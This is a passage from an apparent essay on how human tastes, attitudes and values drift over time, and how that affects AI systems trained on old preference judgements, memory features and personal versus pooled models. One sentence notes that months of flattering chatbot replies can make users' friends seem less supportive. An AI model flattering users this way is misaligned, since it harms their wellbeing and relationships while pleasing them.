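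The table rates how well a fixed preference approximates the real one in each case. The ratings are judgements based on evidence of very uneven quality.

| Kind of preference | Collection (up to a year) | Training (up to nine months) | Deployment (one to two years) | Exposure (weeks or months of use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Usually good, but poor for short-lived trends | Usually good | Uncertain, and worse as the data ages | Poor for things people tire of |
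| Attitude | Good unless a major event intervenes | Good | Good on most issues, poor on a few | Little evidence |
| Value | Good | Good | Good | Little evidence |
| Liking for an AI system's behaviour | Little evidence on natural drift | Little evidence on natural drift | Little evidence on natural drift | Poor for warmth after four weeks, better for helpfulness |

The ratings for attitudes and values fit other research. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that both were fairly stable and changed gradually, and that values seemed to influence attitudes more than the reverse. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* treats fundamental changes in life values as taking years.

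The last row has the weakest evidence, and it matters most to chatbot developers. We have some evidence on how a month of use affects how much people like a chatbot's manner, but hardly any on how that liking would change over a year without use.

### Do new models reset the clock?

A new AI model reflects more recent preferences than the one it replaces only if its developer also collects new judgements. This weakens the objection that companies replace their models so often that old preferences never have time to matter, although the objection is a good one for people who use the default model in ChatGPT.

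Even if each model is trained on new judgements, target age never stays at zero. If the comparisons are three months old at each release and a new model is released every year, target age rises from three months to 15, then drops back to three. If use is steady, the average is nine months. That is short enough to assume stability for values and probably for most attitudes.

A developer can also check for drift before paying for a whole new dataset. If the original dataset is very large, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations is twice its standard error with about 4,400 new answers, each from a different person. Larger shifts need fewer answers, and a shift too small for this check to find is probably too small to matter.

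Surveying simulated people, which are language models that answer as if they were particular individuals, might save money, but new human answers are a better check on whether preferences have changed. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested how consistent simulated answers are. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart crossed the midpoint of the scale 8.1% of the time. People simulated by one language model using existing methods did so 14.9 to 18.1% of the time, so surveying them twice would show changes of opinion that never happened. The paper's own method lowered the rate to 7.4%, but a model still can't simulate a change that happened after its training data ends unless someone tells it about the change.

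Replacing the model doesn't undo the effects of exposure either, and new judgements from first-time users won't reveal them.

### Instructions and memory

Users can also tell a chatbot what they want now, and many chatbots remember it. This is probably the best way to correct for changes in individual tastes. If someone who used to enjoy long replies now asks for short ones, the system can shorten them without a new reward model.

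How much a new statement should count depends on how fast the preference changes. For the Dutch values, one new answer has an error of 0.46, while two answers from separate occasions two years ago have an error of 0.34 when combined. A system that discarded the older answers because of one recent remark would usually predict the person's values less accurately.

The opposite holds for tastes, if the estimate from faces and shapes is roughly right. One new answer has an error of 0.26, while even an unlimited number of two-year-old answers would have an error of at least 0.41, because tastes have changed since. A chatbot with a long memory might therefore work better if it kept old evidence about a user's values but gradually discounted old evidence about their favourite music.

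Unlike a survey answer, a direct request should usually settle what the system does right now. Someone who asks for a short reply because they are in a hurry should get one, but the system shouldn't necessarily store the request as a lasting preference. If it does, it will still give that person short replies next month, when they may no longer be in a hurry.

Systems that learn from feedback also take time to adapt when preferences change. *PREFER* (2026) describes a program that summarises reviews and learns which aspects of a product each reader cares about. When a simulated reader's preferences stayed fixed, the version that learned scored 0.40 on how well the evidence it chose matched them, compared with 0.10 for one that didn't learn. When the researchers gradually moved the reader's interest from one aspect to another, the program followed with a delay, because it received feedback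 only after each summary.

The program recovered better when it chose its evidence with some randomness. Without randomness, it could get stuck on the aspects it had favoured early. The same could happen to a chatbot that has learned that a user likes short replies. If it never offers a longer one, the user has no chance to show that their taste has changed.

Even within a single conversation, a model may keep following earlier information after the user has changed it. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) calls this state inertia and proposes fixing it with a version of DPO that weights training examples by their position in the conversation. So a model may need extra training to follow a current instruction reliably.

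Instructions also work only for preferences that people notice and can put into words. A user can easily ask for fewer bullet points, but will find it much harder to notice that months of flattering replies have made friends seem less supportive. Someone who has come to enjoy the flattery may ask for more.

### What a steady average can hide

Individual preferences can also change a lot while the average drifts only slightly. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses an American survey in which people reported in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The average answer moved only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale, but 41% of the 3,712 people changed their answer, and the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was only 0.47.

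Some of that must be noise. But if the question was as reliable as the average self-description of risk (0.61), people's true positions had a correlation of only about 0.77 over the two years, compared with 0.97 for the Dutch values over the same interval. The interviews came before and after the 2008 financial crisis, so real changes in both directions are plausible. But a single question with four possible answers may be less reliable than average, and at a reliability of 0.50, the true correlation would be 0.94.

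This objection applies much more strongly to personal models than to pooled ones. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, notes that the share of people who support a policy is usually steadier than individual opinions about it. He also cites research in which people's answers correlated at about 0.8 between survey rounds if they agreed with their political party, but at less than 0.2 if they knowingly disagreed with it. A personal model could therefore work well for someone who agrees with their party and badly for someone who doesn't, even if average opinion never changed.

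The kidney study found a similar gap between people. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant, and these models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A single model trained on everyone's answers narrowed the gap to five points, but it made more errors for every group, including the least stable.

Opinions on some issues also change much faster than average. For about 6% of the questions Edelmann and colleagues studied, lasting change made up more than a fifth of the differences in answers that weren't due to error or temporary fluctuation.

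A developer can't make a permanent list of such issues. Vaisey and Kiley compared 176 questions across three overlapping periods. On 58 of them, people's views looked settled in at least one period and showed lasting change in another. Some of these changes may have been too rare to detect every time, but views on government spending, for example, may shift when a new party takes power. They conclude that opinions change permanently only in rare circumstances, which mostly involve major public events.

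That makes the problem more manageable for a pooled model, because developers can see major public events happen. After an election or a financial crisis, they could collect new judgements on the affected subjects and leave the rest of the dataset unchanged.
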